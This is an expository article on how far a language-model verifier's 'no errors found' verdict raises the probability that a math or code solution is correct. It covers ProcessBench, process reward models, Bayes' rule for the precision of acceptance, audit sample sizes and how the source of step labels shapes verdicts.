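# Whether a verifier's "no errors found" verdict shows that a solution is correct

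## What a verifier says when it finds no errors

In research on mathematical reasoning by language models, a verifier is any model or program that judges a proposed solution, and the generator is the model that wrote it. A verifier for step-by-step solutions reads the problem and the numbered steps, then returns either the position of the first wrong step or a report that no step is wrong, called an acceptance. Researchers and engineers use acceptances to choose among answers, end a search, label training data and approve proofs. In each case, they assume that the verifier would seldom accept a flawed solution.

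### The task and its outputs

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions with human labels, defined the task in a form that later work has adopted. Steps are numbered from 0, and the verifier outputs the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is correct. One test case asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The flawed solution in the table below is adapted from one that Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote for this problem. The sound solution starts the same way and diverges at step 2.

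| Step | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine has period 360°, so cos(θ + 360°k) = cos θ for every integer k. | The same. |
| 1 | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | The same. |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152°. | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°). |
| 3 | 152 lies between 0 and 180, so n = 152. | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. |
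| 4 | | 28 lies between 0 and 180, so n = 28. |
| Right output | −1 | 2 |

The identity in step 2 of the flawed solution has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Step 3 applies trigonometry correctly to that false equation. When later steps follow valid rules but depend on a wrong value, it can be hard to define what makes them correct, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error.

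Any output from 0 to 3 on the sound solution is a false rejection, and −1 on the flawed one is a false acceptance. An output of 3 on the flawed solution correctly rejects it but points at the wrong line. Zheng and colleagues count that as a failure, so their score on flawed solutions is location accuracy, the share in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step. The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier rejects, whichever line it points at, so it is always at least as high as location accuracy. Someone deciding whether to trust an acceptance needs the detection rate.

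### Four kinds of verifier

A scalar process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to give each step a correctness score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* by fine-tuning GPT-4 on human labels for individual steps. Their PRM processes the whole solution in one pass and outputs a probability after the last token of each step. They define the product of these probabilities as the probability that every step is correct "under the PRM". Turning scores into a verdict also requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts a solution with no such step as fully correct. A scalar PRM's acceptance therefore means only that no score fell below the chosen threshold, and it comes with no explanation.

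A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its check before it gives a verdict. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that it usually writes one paragraph of checking for each step of the solution, then gives the index. Zheng and colleagues call such models critics and show what one, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote about the flawed cosine solution. It checked the identity in step 2 by trying θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and returned 2. A reader can repeat that test in a few seconds. An output of −1 gives the reader no single test to repeat, because the text is a series of approvals and the reader would have to redo each one.

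Partial checks test some conditions that every correct solution must meet. Unit tests, for example, run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A failed test exposes a bug, but passing every test shows only that the program is right on those inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, examined programs written by Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model. Of those that passed the public tests, 20.7 percent were wrong on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, and 64.5 percent were wrong on the test set of TACO, another collection of coding problems. In mathematics, substituting a proposed answer back into an equation is also a partial check.

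A formal proof checker is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, against fixed rules of logic. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a system that writes Lean proofs, a proof counts as verified only if the file compiles without serious errors and contains no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing piece of proof. Verification shows that the formal statement has been proved, but that statement can leave out what the user wanted, as a software specification did in *SWE-Proof* (2026).

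### What "correct" can mean

A verdict of "no errors" can support three conclusions: that the final answer is right, that every step is valid, or that the proof is complete and justified. The cosine problem is enough to show that these are not equivalent.

Suppose the generator of the flawed solution had applied its false identity a second time, to cos 28°. The two sign errors would have canceled, giving cos 152° and the correct answer, n = 152. A program that compares final answers with a reference would pass this solution, but a step-by-step verifier should return 2.

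Mistakes of this kind are common. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, and the share that contained a wrong step rose with the difficulty of the problems:

| Source of the problems | Right answer, but at least one wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

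In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a gap of similar size in stronger models. On 146 problems with a definite answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B got 80.1 percent of the answers right, but human experts judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7 percent. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. The experts counted logical gaps as well as false steps, so their demanding standard of proof explains part of the difference.

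A solution can be free of errors and still be incomplete. The sound solution in the table shows that 152 works, but not that it is the only integer between 0 and 180 that does. That is acceptable when the problem refers to "the integer n". If the task were to prove that exactly one such integer exists, the solution would also need to state that cosine decreases strictly from 0° to 180°. Without that line, every step would be valid but the proof would be unfinished. An omission can also make the answer wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a problem whose full answer was the set {0, 2}. The system proposed only a = 2, which passed the substitution check. The check could not detect the missing 0 because it received only the 2.

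Omissions fit badly into a format that asks for a step number, because a missing step has none. Zheng and colleagues deal with this by counting a step as wrong if it lacks a justification that the solution's validity depends on. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) have their verifier sort its findings into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps. They concede that a minor gap may just be a concise argument. Automatic checks can also miss omissions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a manual review of 17 solutions on which its correctness filter and GPT-5.4 disagreed. In 10 of these cases, the filter had accepted a solution that left out an important piece of reasoning.

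From here on, a solution is correct if every step is valid and the conclusion doesn't depend on any remaining gap. Many studies compare only final answers, so their results concern a weaker property. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, treats the standard of correctness as the designer's choice: if the target is valid reasoning, a verifier that accepts a right answer reached by flawed reasoning has missed an error.

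### The claim and the premise that carries it

The argument for trusting a "no errors found" verdict is that a solution is correct if each of its steps is correct, and the verifier checked each step and would have reported a wrong one. It reported none, so on this argument the solution is correct.

The link between steps and solution is close to a definition. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, put it as a principle: a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step in it is. Guo and colleagues write the same thing as a product,

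Correctness(S | P) = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ),

where P is the problem, S the solution, and V(sᵢ) is 1 if step i follows from the problem and the earlier steps and 0 if it contains an error. A single zero makes the product zero. Apart from omissions that nobody has pinned to a step, there is little to dispute in this.

In the definition, V records whether an error is present. But in the system that Guo and colleagues built, a language model supplies V, so a 1 means that the model reported no error. The computed product matches the defined one only if the model's judgments are right. Lightman and colleagues make the same substitution in their PRM score, as their phrase "under the PRM" indicates.

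It is easy to show that a verifier checked every step in a weak sense, since a PRM gives each step a score and a generative verifier usually writes a paragraph on each. But the argument that the solution is correct depends on whether the score or paragraph would have been different if the step had been wrong. This has to be tested for a particular verifier on a particular kind of solution, and the detection rate measures it.

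A verifier's detection rate can be very low. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to look for errors in its own responses to OlympiadBench problems. It flagged only 12.5 percent of the incorrect responses, and 46.3 percent of the responses it accepted were incorrect. The larger Qwen3-8B flagged only 8.8 percent of its incorrect responses. When Qwen3-4B did report an error, the response was incorrect 95.8 percent of the time, so its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. These are small models checking their own work, and the same rates should not be assumed for the strongest verifiers of 2026. The results do show that a verifier can keep giving clear verdicts even when it fails to detect most errors.

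Stronger verifiers miss errors too. Lightman and colleagues show several flawed solutions that their GPT-4-based PRM rated highly. In one, the generator plausibly but wrongly counts 5 ways to exchange a ball for one of the same colour, one for each colour. There are 10, because there are 2 balls to choose from each time.

### Who relies on it, and for what

Lightman and colleagues come close to claiming that a solution is correct if a verifier finds no errors in it. They write that when there is no easily checked final answer, determining whether a solution is correct "is equivalent to identifying its first mistake". This is true if the judge is infallible. To produce training labels for smaller models, however, they rely on a fallible judge, marking a solution as correct if and only if their large PRM accepts every step. They warn that a system of this kind is only as reliable as its reward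 model.

The main experiment in "Let's Verify Step by Step" generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and kept the one with the highest score from a process reward model (PRM). The kept solution had the right final answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 69.6 percent for a majority vote among the answers. This method only needs correct solutions to tend to score above flawed ones, so its success is weaker evidence than it may look that a solution is correct when a verifier finds no errors.

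Huang and Yang rely fully on a verifier's "no errors found" verdict to decide that a proof is correct. Their pipeline has a language model write a proof, has a verifier list the problems in it, revises the proof and repeats. It accepts a proof once the verifier has passed it five times out of five. They report correct solutions to 5 of the 6 problems of IMO 2025. The procedure depends on their premise that "Critical errors are seldom missed by the verifier." They base this premise on long experience with the verifier and say that they have no quantitative results on its effectiveness. They expect a few more passes to catch an error that one pass misses, which assumes that the verifier does not miss the same error every time.

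*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also uses a language model's verdicts to estimate how often other models reason soundly, so any flawed reasoning the verifier accepts raises the estimate.

Other researchers reject this inference. Xu and colleagues treat an accepted solution as a candidate that has not yet been refuted, and their training method learns only from rejections. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of language models in economic theory, similarly holds that a verifier that fails to break a claim has only failed to refute it "on the attempts made", and that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the proposer and verifier both judged it correct. Under both positions, acceptance can still be evidence that a solution is correct, but it is not a guarantee, and neither position settles how strong that evidence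 is.

### Names for the two mistakes

Papers differ in what they call these errors. Some use "positive" to mean that a solution is correct, and others use it to mean that the solution contains a mistake, so a "false negative" in one paper can be a "false positive" in another.

| Work | What counts as "positive" | An accepted flawed solution is then a |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | A solution that the PRM rates as correct | False positive |
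| Xu and colleagues | A solution that passes the check | False positive |
| *Checking the Checkers* | A response that earns the reward | False positive |
| Huang and Yang | A pass (they call a wrongly reported error a "false negative") | False positive |
| Zhou and colleagues | A fully correct solution | False acceptance |
| Guo and colleagues | A flawed solution | False negative |
| Jia and colleagues | A partial solution that contains an error | False negative |
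| *Theorist Toolbox* | An objection by the verifier | False negative |

Lightman and colleagues also use "false positive" in a second sense, for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning and so passes an automatic check of answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) takes its terms from the theory of interactive proofs, where a verifier violates soundness if it accepts a flawed argument and completeness if it rejects a valid one. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether the proof itself is complete.

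Zhou and colleagues use neutral terms that avoid the confusion. A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts a flawed solution, and a false rejection occurs when it reports an error in a solution that has none. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a simple example of a false rejection, in which a rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672 because it expected the equal fraction 448/15625. The pass rate is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts. Together, the pass rate and the detection rate describe how a verifier behaves on correct and flawed solutions. A verifier that accepts everything has a perfect pass rate and a detection rate of zero.

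## How much a verdict of no errors raises the probability of correctness

The probability that an accepted solution is correct depends on both the verifier's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of correct solutions among all those checked. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and rejects 80 percent of flawed ones. If 500 of 1,000 solutions are correct, it accepts 475 correct solutions and 100 flawed ones, so 83 percent of the accepted solutions are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 95 correct solutions and 180 flawed ones, so 35 percent of the accepted solutions are correct.

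### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write p for the base rate, β for the pass rate on correct solutions and α for the false-acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the detection rate. Among all solutions, a share pβ are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α are flawed and accepted. The precision of acceptance, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is therefore

P(correct | accepted) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

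*MatryoshkaThinking* (2025), which describes a method in which a model filters and then summarizes its own candidate solutions, uses this formula to predict accuracy after the filtering step. The formula is easier to reason with as odds, the probability that a solution is correct divided by the probability that it is flawed:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × β / α.

The factor β/α is the likelihood ratio of acceptance. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to build reliable systems from unreliable solvers, proves this equation and uses it as its central tool. In the example above, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A base rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.75 gives odds of about 0.53, or a probability of 35 percent. The table applies the equation to other cases.

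| Base rate | After acceptance, ratio 1.1 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 21.7% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Even a nearly useless verifier has a precision above 90 percent in the bottom row, because the generator was already right 90 percent of the time. A verifier with a ratio of 100 has a precision close to 50 percent in the top row.

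Aksu's proof assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's once we know whether the solution is correct. Bayes' rule doesn't need this assumption if someone has measured α and β on the same kind of solutions as those being judged. The assumption matters when people apply rates measured on one generator's solutions to another's, which is risky because *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifier errors change with the generator.

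### Why false acceptances matter most

The pass rate β can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/α. Raising the pass rate from 90 to 100 percent increases the ratio by about 11 percent, while cutting the false-acceptance rate α from 10 to 1 percent multiplies it by ten. A verifier that accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so its acceptances don't change the odds that a solution is correct.

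*Checking the Checkers* collects error rates for two verifiers that differ sharply. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language model acting as verifier wrongly rejected 16.2 percent of correct responses and wrongly accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model tested on other data, wrongly rejected 39.2 percent of correct responses but wrongly accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect ones. These rates imply likelihood ratios for acceptance of about 2.5 and 30. If half the solutions were correct beforehand, an acceptance from the language model would raise the probability of correctness to 71 percent, and one from AceMath-7B-RM would raise it to 97 percent. AceMath-7B-RM is much worse at recognizing correct work, but its acceptances are stronger evidence because it accepts so few incorrect responses. The ratio of 30 may be too high, since the incorrect responses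 in its test were synthetic corruptions, which could be easier to catch than the mistakes that models make on their own.

A high pass rate on correct solutions is useful mainly because it makes rejections more informative. A rejection multiplies the odds that the solution is wrong by (1 − α)/(1 − β), the detection rate divided by the false-rejection rate. If the verifier almost never rejects correct work, this ratio is large even if the verifier catches few flaws, so its rejections can be strong evidence of an error even when its acceptances are very weak evidence of correctness.

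### One-sided verifiability

Xu and colleagues define one-sided verifiability using two conditional probabilities: the probability that a rejected solution is wrong, which must be high, and the probability that an accepted solution is wrong, which "remains non-negligible". They do not set a numerical cutoff for either. They treat an accepted solution only as one not yet refuted.

They measured both shares and the detection rate for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B before any training with these checks. Each cell below gives the 4B model's figure, then the 8B model's.

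| Problems | Check | Wrong among rejected | Wrong among accepted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public unit tests | 100% / 100% | 64.5% / 66.8% | 87.9% / 82.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public unit tests | 100% / 100% | 24.0% / 25.9% | 89.2% / 88.0% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public unit tests | 100% / 100% | 20.7% / 19.7% | 91.3% / 91.4% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Constraint checks | 100% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 34.8% / 56.2% |
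| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model checks its own work | 95.8% / 97.4% | 46.3% / 44.4% | 12.5% / 8.8% |

The entries of 100 percent are true by construction. For code, the standard of correctness was a full test suite that includes the public tests, so a program that fails a public test is necessarily wrong. LiveCodeBench problems have an average of 2.6 public tests and 40 tests in the full suite, so a wrong program could easily pass the public tests. The ZebraLogic puzzles ask for an assignment of features to houses that satisfies a list of clues. The constraint checker tests whether the assignment has the right format and uses permitted values but does not test it against the clues, so an assignment that contradicts every clue could pass.

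Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that its rejections are right, so the result in the last row had to be measured. The prompt contributed to that result. Its instructions were to look for concrete errors that change the answer, ignore incomplete rigor, and accept whenever a suspected problem was ambiguous. These instructions make the verifier less likely to reject correct solutions but more likely to accept flawed ones. With a different prompt, it might have caught more errors and rejected more correct work.

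In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use "one-sided" differently, to describe a design goal. They cap false rejections, for example at 5 percent, and then try to reject as many flawed solutions as possible. A verifier that meets this goal well has a high likelihood ratio of acceptance, while the verifiers that Xu and colleagues call one-sided may have a ratio close to 1.

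### A model checking its own mathematics

The OlympiadBench figures for Qwen3-4B are enough to apply Bayes' rule. Xu and colleagues report only the three percentages in the table, and the rest of this calculation is arithmetic from them.

Let w be the share of all solutions that are wrong. The verifier rejects 12.5 percent of these, so wrong rejected solutions make up 0.125w of the total. They are also 95.8 percent of all rejections, so the share of solutions rejected is 0.125w/0.958, or 0.130w. By the same reasoning, wrong accepted solutions make up 0.875w of the total and are 46.3 percent of all acceptances, so the share accepted is 0.875w/0.463, or 1.890w. The two shares must add up to 1, which gives w = 0.495. For every 1,000 solutions, the counts are then:

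| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 502 | 3 | 505 |
| Wrong | 433 | 62 | 495 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

About 50.5 percent of all the solutions were correct, compared with 53.7 percent of those the verifier accepted. The verifier accepted 99.5 percent of the correct solutions but also 87.5 percent of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of acceptance is 0.995/0.875, or about 1.14.

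The verifier rejects wrong solutions at a rate of 0.125 and correct ones at a rate of about 0.0054, a ratio of roughly 23. A rejection therefore raises the odds that a solution is wrong from about 1 to 1 to about 23 to 1. Rejections are strong evidence, but the verifier rejects only 65 solutions in 1,000. Because it accepts the other 935, an acceptance can't move the probability of correctness far from its starting value.

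The larger model, Qwen3-8B, does no better. By the same calculation, its acceptance of a solution raises the probability that the solution is correct from 53.4 to 55.6 percent. It is about 1.09 times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one, and about 43 times as likely to reject an incorrect solution as a correct one.

Even the 53.7 percent precision is likely too high for someone who needs a sound solution to a hard problem. Xu and colleagues judged correctness by the final answer alone, so some of the 502 accepted solutions they counted as correct may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The figure also averages over easy and hard problems. For 26 percent of the problems, none of 16 sampled solutions had the right answer, so any acceptance among those samples was false. Someone who uses a verifier because a problem is hard is likely to face a lower base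 rate of correct solutions than the average, and therefore lower precision.

### Unit tests and the weight of the base rate

Public tests for code change the odds much more. On LiveCodeBench, about 25 percent of all Qwen3-4B's programs were correct, compared with 76 percent of those that passed the tests. The following figures for Qwen3-4B are also derived from the published percentages.

| Problems | Correct before the check | Correct after acceptance | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
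|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 25.0% | 79.3% | 11.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.5% | 76.0% | 9.3 |
| TACO | 6.2% | 35.5% | 8.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 19.4% | 27.0% | 1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.5% | 53.7% | 1.14 |

A separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 512 samples per problem, provides a partial check on this arithmetic. A single attempt by the untrained model succeeded 26.03 percent of the time on LiveCodeBench and 25.04 percent on CodeContests, both close to the derived base rates.

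The public tests caught nearly the same share of wrong programs on TACO (87.9 percent) as on LiveCodeBench (89.2 percent), and the likelihood ratios are similar. Yet an accepted program was more than twice as likely to be correct on LiveCodeBench. Nearly all of the difference comes from the generator, which was right a quarter of the time on LiveCodeBench and about one time in sixteen on TACO. A developer who assumed that passing programs are as reliable on TACO as on LiveCodeBench would greatly overestimate how often they are correct.

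Nie and colleagues turn the same quantity into a cost. When human experts review every accepted candidate, the number they must read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − p)α / (pβ),

which is 1 divided by the precision of acceptance. For the TACO programs this comes to about 2.8, and for LiveCodeBench about 1.3. Open research problems can be far worse, because correct solutions there are rare. With a base rate of 1 percent, a verifier that passes 95 percent of correct solutions and catches 90 percent of flawed ones would still leave the experts with about 11 candidates to read for each correct one.

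The gap between the code rows and the OlympiadBench row doesn't show that tests beat language models as verifiers in general. The problems differ, the models are small, and the prompt made the self-check lenient. The comparison also counts code as correct if it passes a larger set of tests, which is itself a partial check.

### Why accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 do not answer the question

Papers seldom report the precision of acceptance. They usually report one of three scores:

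- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the pass rate on correct solutions and the detection rate.
- F1, if correct solutions are the positive class, is the harmonic mean of the precision of acceptance and the pass rate.

The table gives all three for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the same data as before.

| Problems | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Precision of acceptance |
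|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 92.0% | 94.6% | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| TACO | 88.7% | 94.0% | 52.4% | 35.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.4% | 56.0% | 69.7% | 53.7% |

On TACO, almost two of every three programs accepted by a verifier with 89 percent accuracy and 94 percent balanced accuracy are wrong. Its accuracy is high because most of the programs are wrong and its tests reject most of those. Nie and colleagues note that when correct solutions are rare, a verifier can get high accuracy by rejecting everything. They also criticize AUROC, a score for how well a verifier ranks correct solutions above flawed ones across all possible thresholds, because a user works at one threshold and the average over the others is a poor guide to performance there.

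Balanced accuracy does not change with the base rate, so it cannot show how much a verdict of no errors raises the probability of correctness, which does depend on the base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for comparing how often several models show some behavior, such as passing a task. Their argument is sound for that purpose, because the gap a verifier measures between two models' success rates is the true gap multiplied by β − α, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy also gives the largest measured gap. For Qwen3-4B's self-check, J is about 0.12, so a true improvement of 10 points would show up as roughly 1.2 points.

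J depends on the difference between β and α, but the value of an acceptance depends on their ratio. An example in Collot and colleagues shows that the two can rank judges differently. Two judges each examined 1,000 cases, of which 200 were positive. Judge A flagged 50 of the positives and 20 of the negatives. Judge B flagged 40 of the positives and none of the negatives. A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.61 to 0.60) and on F1 (about 0.37 to 0.33). If we treat a flag as an acceptance and a positive as a correct solution, 29 percent of A's acceptances were false and none of B's were, so someone relying on an acceptance should prefer B.

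Another weakness of F1 is that it rewards a verifier for rejecting flawed solutions only through precision, which a high base rate of correct solutions can raise even if the verifier is no better. The OlympiadBench score of 69.7 percent is well above TACO's 52.4, but a verifier that accepted every OlympiadBench solution unread would score 67.1. Benchmark scores for step-by-step verifiers come from fixed mixtures of correct and flawed solutions, so they too are a poor guide to precision on a different mixture.

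Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, deal with this by subtracting the base rate. Their "verifier gain" is the precision of acceptance minus the generator's accuracy. This gain is about 50 percentage points for the public tests on LiveCodeBench and about 3 for Qwen3-4B checking its own mathematics. They tested the measure by pairing 12 models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers and letting each generator try again, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted. Pairs with a higher calculated gain did improve more. They also compared 21 post-trained models (models trained further after their initial training on text) across nine sets of tasks. Models that solved more problems tended to be more accurate verifiers, but they did not gain more from checking their own solutions, and they accepted a larger share of their own incorrect solutions.

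### Auditing a sample of accepted solutions

Experts can estimate the precision of acceptance directly, without knowing the base rate or the two error rates, by thoroughly checking a random sample of the solutions that the verifier has accepted and counting how many are correct. A sample of thirty would have been enough to show that Qwen3-4B's self-check was unreliable, since about 14 of them would have had wrong answers.

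A clean audit is harder to interpret. Let e be the true share of accepted solutions that are flawed. The chance that n randomly drawn solutions are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives the largest flaw rate still compatible with a clean audit at 95 percent confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 30 audited solutions with no errors, up to about 10 percent of acceptances could still be false. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 clean cases, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 3,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends adjusting the number in this way for small medical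 trials, where the confidence level may need to differ from the usual 95 percent. Finding one flawed solution in 100 raises the upper limit from about 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

Suppose a verifier rejects all 100 known flawed solutions in a test. The likelihood ratio estimated from the test is infinite, but the verifier's true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Even if the verifier accepts every correct solution, we can only be confident that the ratio is above about 33. If 1 percent of the solutions it checks are correct, then as few as 25 percent of those it accepts may be correct. This is a good reason to audit accepted solutions directly when correct solutions are rare.

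The bound depends on how good the auditors are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If the auditors catch only a share s of the flaws in accepted solutions, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so it doubles if they miss half the flaws. This share may be lower here than the auditors' usual record suggests, because the verifier has already missed every flaw in the sample. A second language model that tends to overlook the same mistakes as the verifier could find no flaws even if many of the accepted solutions were wrong.

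The sample also has to represent the accepted solutions that people will rely on. It should come from the same generator, verifier settings and mix of problems, and be drawn without favoring short or readable solutions. A hundred solutions to five problems provide much less information than a hundred solutions to a hundred problems, since a misconception about one problem can make every solution to it wrong. If the verifier will be used on hard problems, those need a separate audit.

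To estimate how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, auditors need a random sample of its rejections as well as one of its acceptances. With the flaw rates in both samples and the overall share of solutions accepted, they can fill in the same table of counts as for OlympiadBench and calculate the base rate, the pass rate and the detection rate.

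## How process reward models turn step scores into a verdict

The training labels for a scalar PRM determine what its step scores mean. Users then pick a threshold, or a rule for combining the scores, to decide whether to accept or reject a solution. The choice of labels and the choice of threshold or rule both affect how often flawed solutions pass and how often sound ones fail.

### Three sources of step labels

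The most direct source of step labels is human marking. For PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released with their PRM, people marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor but technically valid suggestion). The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and the supervision stops at the first wrong step. Anyone training on the data must decide how to treat the neutral labels. Zheng and colleagues counted them as correct when training their own PRM, which should make it more likely to accept doubtful steps.

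*Math-Shepherd* avoids the cost of human marking by using final answers. To label a step, a language model called the completer writes several continuations from that point, and a program compares their answers with the known one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual ways to turn K continuations into a label:

soft label = (number of continuations with the right answer) / K

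hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the right answer, otherwise 0.

A third option is to prompt a language model to judge each step and use its verdicts as labels.

Training is much the same in all three cases. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score at the end of each step. With y as the label and r as the score, the usual loss for a step is

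−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

If the model cannot tell a group of steps apart and 70 percent of them have the label 1, this loss is lowest when the model gives each step a score of 0.7. A step score therefore estimates how often similar steps were labeled 1. It estimates validity only if the labels record validity.

### Whether success is still reachable

The flawed cosine solution shows how continuation-based labels can go wrong. Its step 2 used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Suppose a completer writes eight continuations from there. Six reach the wrong answer, 28. One computes both values, restarts because their signs differ, and gets the correct answer, 152. Another applies the false identity again, which cancels the first error and also gives 152. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25, and the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as correct.

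The opposite mistake, labeling a correct step as wrong, is common on hard problems. If the completer can rarely solve the problem, all eight continuations from a correct first step may fail, and the step gets the label 0.

Let q be the chance that one continuation from a given step reaches the right answer. With eight continuations, the hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. For q = 0.1, this is 57 percent, whether the step is wrong and the completer occasionally corrects it, or the step is correct and the completer seldom solves the rest. A PRM that predicted this probability perfectly would score a step above 0.5 whenever q exceeded about 8 percent.

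In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that training a process reward model (PRM) on continuations confuses two kinds of model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, regardless of what follows, while a value model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Training on continuations therefore produces a value model, even when developers call it a PRM.

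### What the label source does to the verdicts

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same base model on labels from each source and tested them on ProcessBench. The table uses ProcessBench's F1, which is the harmonic mean of location accuracy and the pass rate on correct solutions, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of problems. The middle columns give the pass rate, then location accuracy.

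| Source of labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 95.3% / 53.1% | 87.3% / 35.7% | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 99.0% / 44.0% | 97.1% / 24.7% | 46.5 |
| Continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 91.2% / 62.3% | 41.3% / 12.7% | 40.1 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 95.9% / 46.4% | 93.8% / 7.4% | 28.9 |

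The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions and differ only in the labels. Continuations did better on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad problems, probably because a completer nearly always finishes an easy problem from a sound step. Eight failures on an easy problem are therefore strong evidence of an error, but on an olympiad problem they may show only that the problem is hard.

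Of the two models trained on continuations, the one trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts almost every correct solution on OlympiadBench but locates only 7.4 percent of first errors. The other rejects more than half of the correct solutions and still locates few errors. Both models may detect that a solution contains an error more often than they locate the first one.

Labels from a judge have their own bias, because the judge misses errors. When Zheng and colleagues tested the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, by majority vote over eight attempts, it located only 38.7 percent of first errors on OlympiadBench. Any wrong step that the judge passes becomes a positive training example, and the PRM learns to pass similar steps. The resulting PRM accepts the largest share of correct solutions of any model in the table, and it locates fewer errors on OlympiadBench than the judge did.

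Human labels gave the best average with the least data, even though the labelled problems all came from MATH, which is easier than OlympiadBench.

### Drift towards the final answer

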